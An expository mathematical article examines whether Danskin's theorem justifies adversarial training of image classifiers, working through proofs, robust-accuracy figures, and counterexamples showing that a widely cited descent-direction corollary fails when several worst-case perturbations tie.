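# Danskin's theorem and the guarantees claimed for adversarial training of neural networks

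## Adversarial training and the claim made for it

Adversarial training is a way to train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not cause wrong answers. During training, an attack searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the network learns from the altered image. The usual mathematical justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory that gives the derivative of a maximum.

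A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable parameters, collectively θ. For an image x, it returns a probability for each possible label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad this answer is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability shrinks. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this on small random batches of training images.

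Networks fitted in this way classify ordinary images well, but can be made to misclassify them by changes so small that a person would still give the images the same label. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack had altered them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the clean photographs correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

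### The min-max problem

Before one can ask for a robust network, one has to fix what the attacker may do. Mądry and colleagues did this with a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to an input. Their S is a box: no pixel value may move by more than ε. For MNIST they took ε = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For CIFAR-10 they took ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) for the loss when the attacker has added δ to the image x. The robust loss on that image is

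φ(θ) = max { g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S }

and the training problem is to make its average over the data as small as possible:

minimise over θ:  E [ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ S } ]

where E is the average over images and their labels. Problems of this min-max form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

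No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so an algorithm has to look for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in S and repeats the step

δₜ₊₁ = Π [ δₜ + α · sign(∇δ g(θ, δₜ)) ]

The gradient here is with respect to the perturbation, with θ fixed. Each step raises a pixel value by α where the gradient is positive and lowers it by α where the gradient is negative. Π then projects the result to the nearest point of S, which for a box means clipping any coordinate that lies beyond ±ε. The method is called "descent" because steps uphill on the loss are steps downhill on its negative. The sign of the gradient gives the direction of steepest ascent when a step is measured by its largest coordinate, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. A single such step of length ε is the fast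 gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the 6.4% figure.

One step of adversarial training then goes as follows. Draw a batch of labelled images. For each image run PGD at the current θ (seven steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST in the 2017 experiments) and keep the final perturbation, δ̂. Treat δ̂ as a constant, compute the gradient of g(θ, δ̂) with respect to θ, average it over the batch, and update

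θ ← θ − η ∇θ g(θ, δ̂)

where η is the learning rate.

Adversarial training can be worked through by hand for a linear classifier with two inputs. Let the correct label be +1 and the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where the score m = w·x is positive when the answer is right. Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.3. The clean score is 1 and the clean loss is 0.313. The loss rises as the score falls, so its input gradient has signs (−, +) everywhere. PGD with α = 0.1, starting from zero, reaches the corner δ = (−0.3, 0.3) in three steps and stays there. That corner is the exact maximiser, with a score of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644. One update of w with η = 0.1 and δ fixed gives w = (2.033, −0.938). The attacker's best choice is still the same corner, and the robust loss has fallen to 0.597.

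In a deep network, the signs of the input gradient vary within the box, the loss has many local maxima, and the attacker's best choice can jump when θ changes.

### The argument from Danskin's theorem

The update treats δ̂ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. One might expect the derivative of φ to contain a further term for the way the attacker's choice shifts as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem is the reason usually given for leaving that term out. Laid out as separate lines, the argument of Mądry and colleagues runs:

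1. The loss g(θ, δ) is continuously differentiable in θ: its gradient exists everywhere and varies without jumps.
2. The perturbation set S is compact, which for a set of pixel changes means closed and bounded.
3. The attack finds a maximiser, a δ in S at which g(θ, δ) equals φ(θ).
4. Therefore, by a corollary that they drew from Danskin's theorem, the negative gradient of g with respect to θ at that maximiser is a descent direction for φ, unless it is zero: a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss.
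5. Therefore gradient descent on attacked images keeps lowering the robust loss, and training solves the min-max problem.

Line 2 holds for the boxes and balls that most experiments use. Lines 1 and 3 do not hold for the networks in the paper, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. The networks contain ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and so have a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and max-pooling units, which output the largest of a few neighbouring values and have a kink wherever two values tie for largest. PGD also finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training would never hit, but they ultimately relied on experiments to address both problems. The experiments suggested to them that the gradients were usable anyway.

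Later papers tend to repeat both the justification and the disclaimer. Maini and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem to write the gradient of the robust loss as an equality, then added a few lines later that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because nobody solves the inner problem exactly.

Line 4 is wrong as it stands, though nobody acknowledged this in 2017. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss. Line 5 would need more support even if line 4 were correct. A descent direction lowers φ only if the step is short enough, and because φ is not convex, a series of steps that each lower φ can still end at a high value.

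### The evidence from experiments

The evidence for line 3 came from restarting the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist, but took the result to mean that gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them.

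For line 5, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss on attacked training images, which fell steadily on both datasets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any perturbation in S gives a loss no greater than the maximum. The plotted curve is therefore only a lower bound on the robust loss, and it can fall while the robust loss stays the same. In the same paper, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM reached 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples but 0.0% on PGD examples. FGSM had stopped finding perturbations that fooled the network, though such perturbations still existed. The PGD curve is more persuasive because PGD-trained networks also partly withstood attacks stronger than those used in training.

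| Network (2017) | Clean images | PGD with as many steps as in training | Strongest PGD attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.8% | 93.2% (40 steps) | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.3% | 50.0% (7 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Accuracy falls in both rows as the attack gets stronger, as it must, because accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation. RobustBench now tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists the 2017 method at 44.04% accuracy.

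The best robust accuracy on that leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust networks on the list, all from 2018 to 2024, and put the best clean accuracy of any ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 99.5%. MeanSparse, a variant of the record network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, reached 72.03%. *DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% for a defence that adds noise, but it is safer not to rank that number with the others, because RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness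 at test time. Huang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences.

The argument also applies differently to the newer networks. Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the objection from ReLU kinks does not apply to their networks. The objection to line 3 still applies, because their training attack is ten steps of PGD. They also minimised the TRADES loss, which balances performance on clean and attacked images, so they were not minimising exactly φ.

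### Four things called a guarantee

Mądry and colleagues described their method as a path to networks with guaranteed robustness. The word "guaranteed" is used for at least four different claims, and proving one of them does not prove the next.

The most modest claim is that a single update lowers the robust loss φ. A descent direction has some threshold η₀ such that every step along it with a learning rate below η₀ lowers φ. The definition does not give the size of η₀, and in practice trainers choose learning rates by trial. If line 4 were true, it would guarantee only that such a threshold exists.

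A convergence guarantee means that the parameters approach a stationary point over the whole run, though individual steps may increase φ. At a stationary point, the gradient of φ, or some generalisation of it for functions with kinks, is zero. The guarantee does not limit how high φ is at that point. When Mądry and colleagues trained small-capacity networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same class for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. Such a run may well have converged, even though a network that ignores its input cannot get its average cross-entropy below log 10, about 2.3, when there are ten equally common classes.

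They had in mind a small final value of the robust loss when they wrote that small adversarial loss "gives a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network". With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2, about 0.693, means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so if φ(θ) is below log 2 on an image, the network classifies that image correctly under every perturbation in S. The reasoning is sound, but it requires the true maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it. The guarantee also covers only the images for which one has shown that the maximum loss is below log 2. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse while the training loss is still falling.

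Mądry and colleagues said that solving the min-max problem is not enough and that its value must also be small. On CIFAR-10, this value probably cannot be very small. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the network and dataset. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the perturbation had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

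A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in S changes a particular network's answer on a particular input, and it holds however the network was trained. An attack can only show that a bad perturbation exists, so ruling out all of them takes a different method, usually computing a bound on the network's output over all of S. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness. This share can never exceed the accuracy under attack, and the share of images on which the network is actually robust lies between the two. RobustBench lists one five-layer network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, a gap of only 0.4 percentage points, though the network gets only 44.73% of clean images right. The leaderboard gives no provable figure for the record network, so its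 73.71% is an upper bound with no corresponding lower bound.

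## What Danskin's theorem states and what each assumption does

John M. Danskin developed the theorem in the 1960s for military planning. A defender has to build installations "in concrete" long before a battle, and an attacker who knows exactly what they are then picks the most damaging attack. To compare building plans, the defender needs to know how the damage from the most damaging attack changes as the plan changes. Danskin had to study "a new kind of derivative" to work this out. In adversarial training, the trainer likewise fixes θ first, and the attacker then chooses δ with full knowledge of θ.

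### The statement

The theorem concerns φ(θ), the robust loss on one image, and has three assumptions:

- S is nonempty and compact, and g is continuous in δ.
- For each fixed δ in S, g has a gradient with respect to θ, written ∇θ g(θ, δ).
- This gradient is jointly continuous, which means that it changes only a little when θ and δ both change a little at the same time.

Under these assumptions φ is locally Lipschitz: near any θ, its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. It also has a directional derivative in every direction h, namely

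φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) }

Here S*(θ) is the set of maximisers, and φ′(θ; h) is the limit of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t as t shrinks to zero from above. The rate at which the robust loss changes along h is the largest of the rates obtained by holding each worst perturbation fixed and differentiating the loss along h. A perturbation that falls just short of the maximum at θ does not affect this rate.

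The theorem does not require convexity in θ, concavity in δ or a unique maximiser. In *The directional derivative*, a chapter of a book on weapons allocation, Danskin (1967) let S, the set the attacker chooses from, be any compact topological space, and told readers they could think of it as a closed and bounded set.

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem in nearly this form in an appendix, but leave out the continuity of g in δ. This is harmless for a neural network, whose loss is continuous in the input, but the statement is false in general without it. Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, and for every θ let g equal δ when δ < 1 and 0 when δ = 1. The gradient in θ is zero everywhere, so it is jointly continuous, but the attacker can bring g as close to 1 as they like without reaching it, so S*(θ) is empty. Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, includes a slightly weaker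 condition that is enough, which is that the value of g at a point may exceed the values around it but may not drop below them.

### Why the attacker's response drops out

The formula contains no term for how the worst perturbation changes with θ. A one-parameter example illustrates this. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with S the interval from −2 to 2. For θ in the same interval, the maximiser is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 1, holding δ fixed at its maximiser, 1, gives the line θ − 1/2, which has slope 1, the same as the slope of θ²/2 at that point.

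If θ moves to 1.1, an attacker who adapts gets a loss of 0.605, and one who stays at δ = 1 gets 0.600. At θ = 1.2, the two losses are 0.720 and 0.700. Doubling the move quadruples the gain from adapting, from 0.005 to 0.020, so for a small enough move the gain is negligible compared with the move.

φ and the loss at the fixed maximiser have the same value and slope at θ, but φ curves above that loss away from θ. Mądry and colleagues' description of the two as "locally the same" is therefore a little too strong. The gradient does not show how quickly the functions separate, which is one reason the theorem cannot provide a safe learning rate.

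### The proof

The proof bounds the slope of φ between two values of θ from above and below. Each bound comes from evaluating the loss at one value with a perturbation that maximizes the loss at the other.

For the lower bound, take any maximiser δ* at θ. The attacker may still use it at θ + th, so φ(θ + th) is at least g(θ + th, δ*), while φ(θ) is exactly g(θ, δ*). Therefore

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)] / t

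and the right-hand side tends to h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*) as t shrinks. Since this holds for every maximiser, the slope of φ is at least the largest of these numbers. So far the proof has used only the existence of a maximiser and the derivative of g there. As Yu points out, this half needs no topology on S at all.

For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximiser at the new point θ + th. The attacker could have used it at θ too, so φ(θ) is at least g(θ, δₜ), and

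[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≤ [g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ)] / t = h · ∇θ g(θ + sh, δₜ)

for some s between 0 and t, by the mean value theorem. Now let t shrink to zero. The perturbations δₜ may jump around, but because S is compact, one can pick out a sequence of them that converges to some δ̄ in S. This δ̄ is a maximiser at θ: each δₜ did at least as well at θ + th as every other perturbation, and by continuity the comparison still holds in the limit. Joint continuity of the gradient then makes the right-hand side converge to h · ∇θ g(θ, δ̄), which is one of the numbers in Danskin's formula. The slope of φ is therefore at most the largest of them, and the two bounds meet.

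The Lipschitz property follows from the same kind of comparison. For θ in a closed ball, the gradient of g is continuous on a compact set of pairs (θ, δ), so its length is at most some constant K. Moving θ a distance r inside the ball changes g by at most Kr for every δ, so it changes the maximum by at most Kr.

Joint continuity is the assumption that is easiest to overlook. One might hope that it is enough for g to be continuous, and smooth in θ for each fixed δ. A counterexample is

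g(θ, δ) = 2θ²δ / (θ² + δ²), with g(0, 0) = 0 and δ between 0 and 1.

At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. The slope in θ is also zero for every δ, so Danskin's formula would make φ flat there. But for small nonzero θ the attacker does best with δ = |θ|, which gives φ(θ) = |θ|. The robust loss therefore has a kink at zero and rises at rate 1 on both sides. The formula fails because the slope of g in θ equals 1 whenever θ = δ > 0, however small both are, but is 0 at θ = 0. As a result, the slopes at δₜ in the upper bound no longer converge to the slope at δ̄.

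ReLU units can also break joint continuity. For that case, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general theorem, based on Clarke's directional derivative, that allows g to have kinks.

### When the robust loss has a gradient

If φ has a gradient v at θ, its slope in direction h is h · v, and its slopes in the directions h and −h add up to zero. Danskin's formula gives this sum for any φ that meets the assumptions:

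φ′(θ; h) + φ′(θ; −h) = max { h · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) } − min { h · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) }

The right-hand side is zero for every h only if all maximisers give the same gradient. Conversely, if they all give the same gradient v, the formula reduces to h · v, and v is the gradient of φ at θ because φ is locally Lipschitz. So φ is differentiable at θ exactly when all maximisers give the same gradient.

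A single maximiser guarantees this, but it can also hold when there are many. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had become a threshold that outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If a pixel is so dark that the attacker cannot raise it above the threshold, changing it within the attacker's limits has no effect on the loss. An attacker who has one worst perturbation can therefore get infinitely many others by altering such pixels. The network computes the same thing for all of them, so they all give the same gradient in θ.

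The slope of the average robust loss over a batch of images is the average of the images' slopes. At a kink, an image's slope jumps by the largest minus the smallest slope given by its maximisers, which is never negative, so kinks from different images cannot cancel. If even one image has maximisers that give different parameter gradients, the loss of the whole batch has no gradient.

### A linear classifier with a kink

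Disagreement among maximisers does not require a deep network or a ReLU. Take a linear classifier with weights w = (1, 0), an input x = (1, 1) with label y = 1, and an attacker who may move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The logistic loss is

g(w, δ) = log(1 + exp(−y w · (x + δ)))

The function has derivatives of every order in both w and δ, and S is a closed square, so all the assumptions of the theorem hold.

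Here the inner maximum has a formula. The attacker's best move, against the sign of each weight, takes ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), or ε‖w‖₁, off the score. The robust loss is therefore

φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁))

At w = (1, 0), the exponent is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and φ = 0.474. The term ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable where any weight is zero, and here w₂ = 0.

Danskin's theorem finds the same kink by way of the maximisers. The score under attack is 1 + δ₁, so the attacker has to set δ₁ = −0.5 but can put δ₂ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. S*(w) is a whole edge of the square. At a point on this edge the gradient in w is −0.378 × (0.5, 1 + δ₂), where 0.378 is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong label. With e₂ for the direction in which only w₂ increases, the slopes are:

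| Maximiser | Gradient in w | Slope along +e₂ | Slope along −e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.189, −0.189) | −0.189 | +0.189 |
| δ = (−0.5, 0) | (−0.189, −0.378) | −0.378 | +0.378 |
| δ = (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.189, −0.566) | −0.566 | +0.566 |
| Robust loss φ (largest slope on the edge) | none | −0.189 | +0.566 |

The last two entries do not cancel, so φ has no gradient at this point. A direct calculation gives the same result. Moving w₂ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the robust loss by 0.0019, and moving it to −0.01 raises the loss by 0.0057. The function is smooth along w₁, where the slopes are −0.189 and +0.189.

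While w₂ is zero, the loss does not depend on δ₂, so PGD leaves δ₂ wherever the random start put it. Two runs from the same w will return different gradients, both from exact maximisers. In this example, all the gradients on the edge point in broadly similar directions, and a small step against any of them lowers φ, though φ may fall more slowly than the loss at the fixed perturbation. For δ₂ = 0, the loss at that perturbation falls at a rate of 0.178 along the update (the squared length of the gradient), but the robust loss falls at only 0.107, because the attacker switches to δ₂ = −0.5.

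### The convex version and the envelope theorem

Milgrom (1999) counted at least three different "envelope theorems" in economics. In machine learning, people similarly mistakenly treat the directional formula, a theorem about convex functions and an envelope theorem as the same result.

The convex version appears in Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Nonlinear Programming*. It adds the assumption that g is convex in θ for each fixed δ, meaning that the function never rises above a straight line drawn between two points on its graph. The robust loss is then convex too, and one can describe all of its subgradients. A subgradient at θ is a vector v such that

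φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) for every θ′

In other words, the linear function with slope v touches φ at θ and lies on or below it everywhere else. The subdifferential ∂φ(θ) is the set of all these vectors, and the theorem identifies it:

∂φ(θ) = conv { ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) }

where conv, the convex hull, adds every weighted average of the gradients. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in w, so this version covers the example above. There the subdifferential is the line segment from (−0.189, −0.189) to (−0.189, −0.566).

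If g is convex in θ and the subdifferential of φ at θ contains zero, the inequality that defines the subdifferential makes θ a global minimum of φ. Convexity also lets Yu prove the upper bound without assuming that the gradient is jointly continuous. The proof instead uses the fact that, for a convex function, the quotient [g(θ + th, δ) − g(θ, δ)] / t never increases as t shrinks. The counterexample with the kink at zero does not contradict Yu's result, because its g levels off for large θ and is therefore not convex.

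A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, even without ReLUs. For example, with two weights a and b in series, the score is ab and the loss is log(1 + exp(−ab)). The loss is 0.018 at both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The claims about convexity and subgradients fail for such a network. The directional formula still holds because its proof does not use convexity, and *First and Second-Order Directional Derivatives of a Max-Type Function* also derives it without that assumption.

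The envelope theorem in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) puts no conditions on S. It assumes instead that φ has a gradient at θ. If δ* is a maximiser at θ and g(·, δ*) also has a gradient there, then the two gradients are equal. This is because the difference g(θ′, δ*) − φ(θ′) is never positive and is zero at θ′ = θ, so it has a maximum there and its gradient must be zero.

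This does not require compactness, continuity in δ or any condition on how the gradient varies. But it assumes that the gradient of φ exists, which is often what one wants to prove, so it gives no information at the kink of the linear classifier. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on networks that learn to generate images by competing with a second network, extends the proof from one parameter to many. The paper also contrasts the result, in its appendix, with Danskin's theorem, whose assumptions do not guarantee a gradient and so in general yield only directional derivatives.

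Milgrom and Segal's second result holds across kinks. Roughly, if the slopes of g along a line have an integrable bound and maximisers exist almost everywhere on it, one can pick any maximiser at each point and integrate the slopes to get the exact change in φ. In the linear example, as w₂ goes from −0.01 to 0.01 with w₁ = 1, the attacker has a free choice only at w₂ = 0, and a single point does not affect an integral. Sinander (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, proved that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition on the choices. This condition is generally weaker than optimality, so choices that satisfy the formula need not be maximisers.

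Under Danskin's assumptions, φ is locally Lipschitz, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a gradient at almost every θ. At each such θ, the envelope theorem applies, and the gradient of the loss at any exact maximiser is the gradient of φ. Training may still reach points where φ has no gradient, because minima of such functions often lie where several perturbations tie for the maximum.

The three theorems need different assumptions:

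| Assumption | What it secures | Directional formula | Convex version | Envelope theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is compact and g is continuous in δ | A maximiser exists, and maximisers at nearby θ lead to a maximiser at θ | needed | needed | not needed, if a maximiser exists at θ |
| g has a gradient in θ for fixed δ | Each perturbation has a definite slope in every direction | needed | needed for the formula with gradients | needed at the maximiser |
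| The gradient of g is jointly continuous | Slopes at nearby maximisers converge, and φ is locally Lipschitz | needed | not needed | not needed |
| g is convex in θ | φ is convex, and gradients at maximisers are subgradients | not needed | needed | not needed |
| φ has a gradient at θ | All maximisers at which g has a gradient give the same one | not needed | not needed | needed |

Compactness is sufficient for the directional formula, but Yu proves a related formula without it, assuming instead that the difference quotients converge at a common rate for all δ.

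### How papers on neural networks cite the theorem

The well-known 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives the convex version under the name "Danskin's Theorem" and applies it to a statistical model with Gaussian data. The loss is not convex in the mean and covariance of the Gaussian, so the proof first switches to parameters in which it is. This use is sound, but a reader who learns the theorem from this paper could easily conclude that it always requires convexity or always gives subgradients.

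*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), which trains a group of connected agents, cites Danskin's theorem and obtains subgradients of the robust loss by evaluating the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. This is correct for a convex loss, but for a deep network the inequality that defines a subgradient can fail, so the term would need another definition.

Other papers write a plain gradient. Maini and colleagues and *ATZSL* (2019), a paper on recognising classes absent from the training images, both equate the gradient of the adversarial loss with the gradient at the worst image. Their equations are correct wherever all maximisers give the same gradient. Maini and colleagues' disclaimer concerned only the inexact attack, but an exact attack would not make the equations correct everywhere. In the linear classifier above, the attack is exact and the gradient of the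 adversarial loss does not exist.

*MMA Training* (2018), which proposes training a classifier to push its decision boundary away from the data, uses the directional form of the theorem. Along any direction in parameter space, the network's output is a polynomial for at least a short distance. The proof combines this fact with Yu's version of the theorem, which does not need a full gradient. Networks with kinks come closer to meeting the conditions of this version. But the proof sketch relies on continuity of the loss, while Yu's theorem also requires the slopes to be semicontinuous, a condition ReLU networks can violate.

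The distinction between a gradient and a directional derivative matters most for the claim that the update lowers the robust loss. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which compares attacks on a model's inputs with attacks on its parameters, includes a problem whose inner step is a minimisation. Danskin's formula then gives the directional derivative as the smallest slope over all minimisers. Along the negative gradient at any one minimiser, the slope at that minimiser is minus the squared length of the gradient, so the smallest slope is no greater than this. The negative of any nonzero gradient at an exact minimiser is therefore a descent direction.

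With an inner maximum, the formula takes the largest slope, which reverses the inequality. Minus the squared length is now a lower bound on the slope of φ, and the slope can be anywhere above it. In the linear classifier, the slope was still negative, at −0.107 compared with a bound of −0.178, but in the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues it is positive.

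## When several perturbations are equally bad

Line 4 of the argument for adversarial training comes from Corollary A.2 in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper. Let δ̄ be any maximiser, and let v be the gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ̄) that the training update uses. According to the corollary, −v is a descent direction for the robust loss φ whenever v is not zero. This is true if δ̄ is the only maximiser, but it can be false if several perturbations tie for the maximum, and the update can then raise φ at every learning rate.

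### The gap in the proof

Mądry and colleagues put the direction h = v into Danskin's formula. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the largest slope is at least the slope at δ̄:

φ′(θ; v) = max { v · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) } ≥ v · v = ‖v‖² > 0

This proves that φ rises along +v. They concluded that φ falls along −v. That would follow if φ had a gradient at θ, because slopes in opposite directions would then sum to zero. But a directional derivative is one-sided. It depends only on the values of φ ahead of θ in the chosen direction, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

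To find out what happens along −v, one has to put −v into the formula:

φ′(θ; −v) = max { −v · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) } = −min { v · ∇θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) }

So −v is a descent direction exactly when v has a positive dot product with the gradient at every maximiser, meaning that it makes an angle of less than 90° with each of those gradients. If there is only one maximiser, v always meets this condition, because the only dot product is ‖v‖². Mądry and colleagues include the case of a single maximiser in their statement of Danskin's theorem, a few lines above the corollary, but the corollary doesn't require the maximiser to be unique.

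The simplest counterexample has one parameter. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. The gradient in θ at δ = 1 is 1, so by the corollary a move to the left should lower φ, but φ rises at rate 1. Cevher (2023) uses this example in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* and labels the corollary "proven wrong!". With an inner minimum, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, the value would be −|θ|, which decreases in both directions from zero, and the corollary would hold.

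Cevher adds that −v is necessarily a descent direction only when the maximiser is unique. That condition is a little too strict, because −v is also a descent direction when there are several maximisers whose gradients agree or point in broadly similar directions, as they did for the linear classifier in the previous section.

Other papers have repeated the mistake. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes an attack based on Taylor expansions, attributes the claim about descent directions to Danskin's theorem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* correctly makes the weaker claim that one exact maximiser gives one element of the subdifferential of φ. But stepping against an element of the subdifferential does not always lower the function. In the example of |θ|, the subdifferential at zero is the interval from −1 to 1, and a step against any nonzero element raises φ.

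### A step that raises the robust loss at every learning rate

One can object that |θ| has its minimum at zero, so no update could have lowered it. The next example has two parameters, and φ has no minimum anywhere. Let

g(θ, δ) = ((1 + 3δ)/2) θ₁ + θ₂, with δ between −1 and 1.

The coefficient of θ₁ runs from −1, at δ = −1, to 2, at δ = 1. The attacker chooses whichever end gives the larger loss, so

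φ(θ) = max(2θ₁, −θ₁) + θ₂

The loss is linear in θ and S is compact, so all the assumptions of Danskin's theorem hold. At θ = (0, 0) every δ is again a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1, where the gradient is (2, 1). The update moves θ to (−2η, −η). The loss at δ = 1 falls to −5η, the full decrease predicted from the gradient. But the attacker can switch to δ = −1, where the loss is 2η − η = η, so the robust loss has risen from 0 to η. This happens for every positive η, so a smaller learning rate does not prevent it.

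With η = 0.1, the outcome depends on which of the tied perturbations the attack happens to return:

| Maximiser returned | Gradient | New θ | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | New robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | (2, 1) | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| δ = 0 | (0.5, 1) | (−0.05, −0.1) | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| δ = −1/3 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| δ = −1 | (−1, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

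By the dot-product test, the update lowers φ only if δ lies strictly between −2/3 and 1/3. At θ = 0 the loss does not depend on δ, so PGD leaves δ at its random starting point. If that point is drawn uniformly from the allowed interval, the update fails to lower φ half the time.

The best row in the table has the gradient (0, 1), which is the shortest vector in the convex hull of all the maximisers' gradients. More generally, if the shortest vector u* in the hull is not zero, then −u* is a descent direction. Moving from u* slightly towards any other vector u in the hull stays inside the hull and cannot make the vector shorter, so u* · u ≥ ‖u*‖². Every maximiser's gradient therefore has a positive dot product with u*, and φ falls at rate ‖u*‖² along −u*.

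No other direction descends more steeply, because for any direction d of length 1, Danskin's formula gives a slope of at least d · u*, which is never below −‖u*‖. If u* is zero, no slope is negative, so φ has no descent direction at θ, as at the minimum of |θ|.

The loss in this example is artificial, but the same thing happens in ordinary adversarial training of a linear classifier. Take the logistic loss, weights w = (1, 0), an input x = (1, 0) with label 1, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.6. The second coordinate of the input carries no information. To maximize the loss, the attacker must set δ₁ = −0.6, which lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.5130, but can choose any δ₂ from −0.6 to 0.6. The gradient with respect to w is −0.401 × (0.4, δ₂).

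If the attack returns δ₂ = 0.6, an update with η = 0.1 changes the weights to (1.016, 0.024). The second weight is now positive only because the attacker happened to push the second coordinate upwards. The attacker can now push it downwards instead, which raises the robust loss to 0.5162. With a random start for δ₂, 56% of the possible updates raise the robust loss. An update using the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, −0.401 × (0.4, 0), leaves the second weight at zero and lowers the robust loss.

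### Whether rare ties matter

The natural defence of the corollary is that exact ties are rare. When g is smooth and the attack is exact, the update uses the true gradient of φ at almost every θ. In the two-parameter example, an update can raise φ at every learning rate only on the line θ₁ = 0, and parameters drawn from a continuous distribution land on this line with probability zero.

Averaging over data can even remove the kinks altogether. Suppose each image has a robust loss |θ − c|, with its kink at a different c, and c is spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The average over all such images is (θ² + 1)/2 for θ in the same interval, which is smooth. With finitely many images the kinks remain, but each becomes smaller as the number of images grows.

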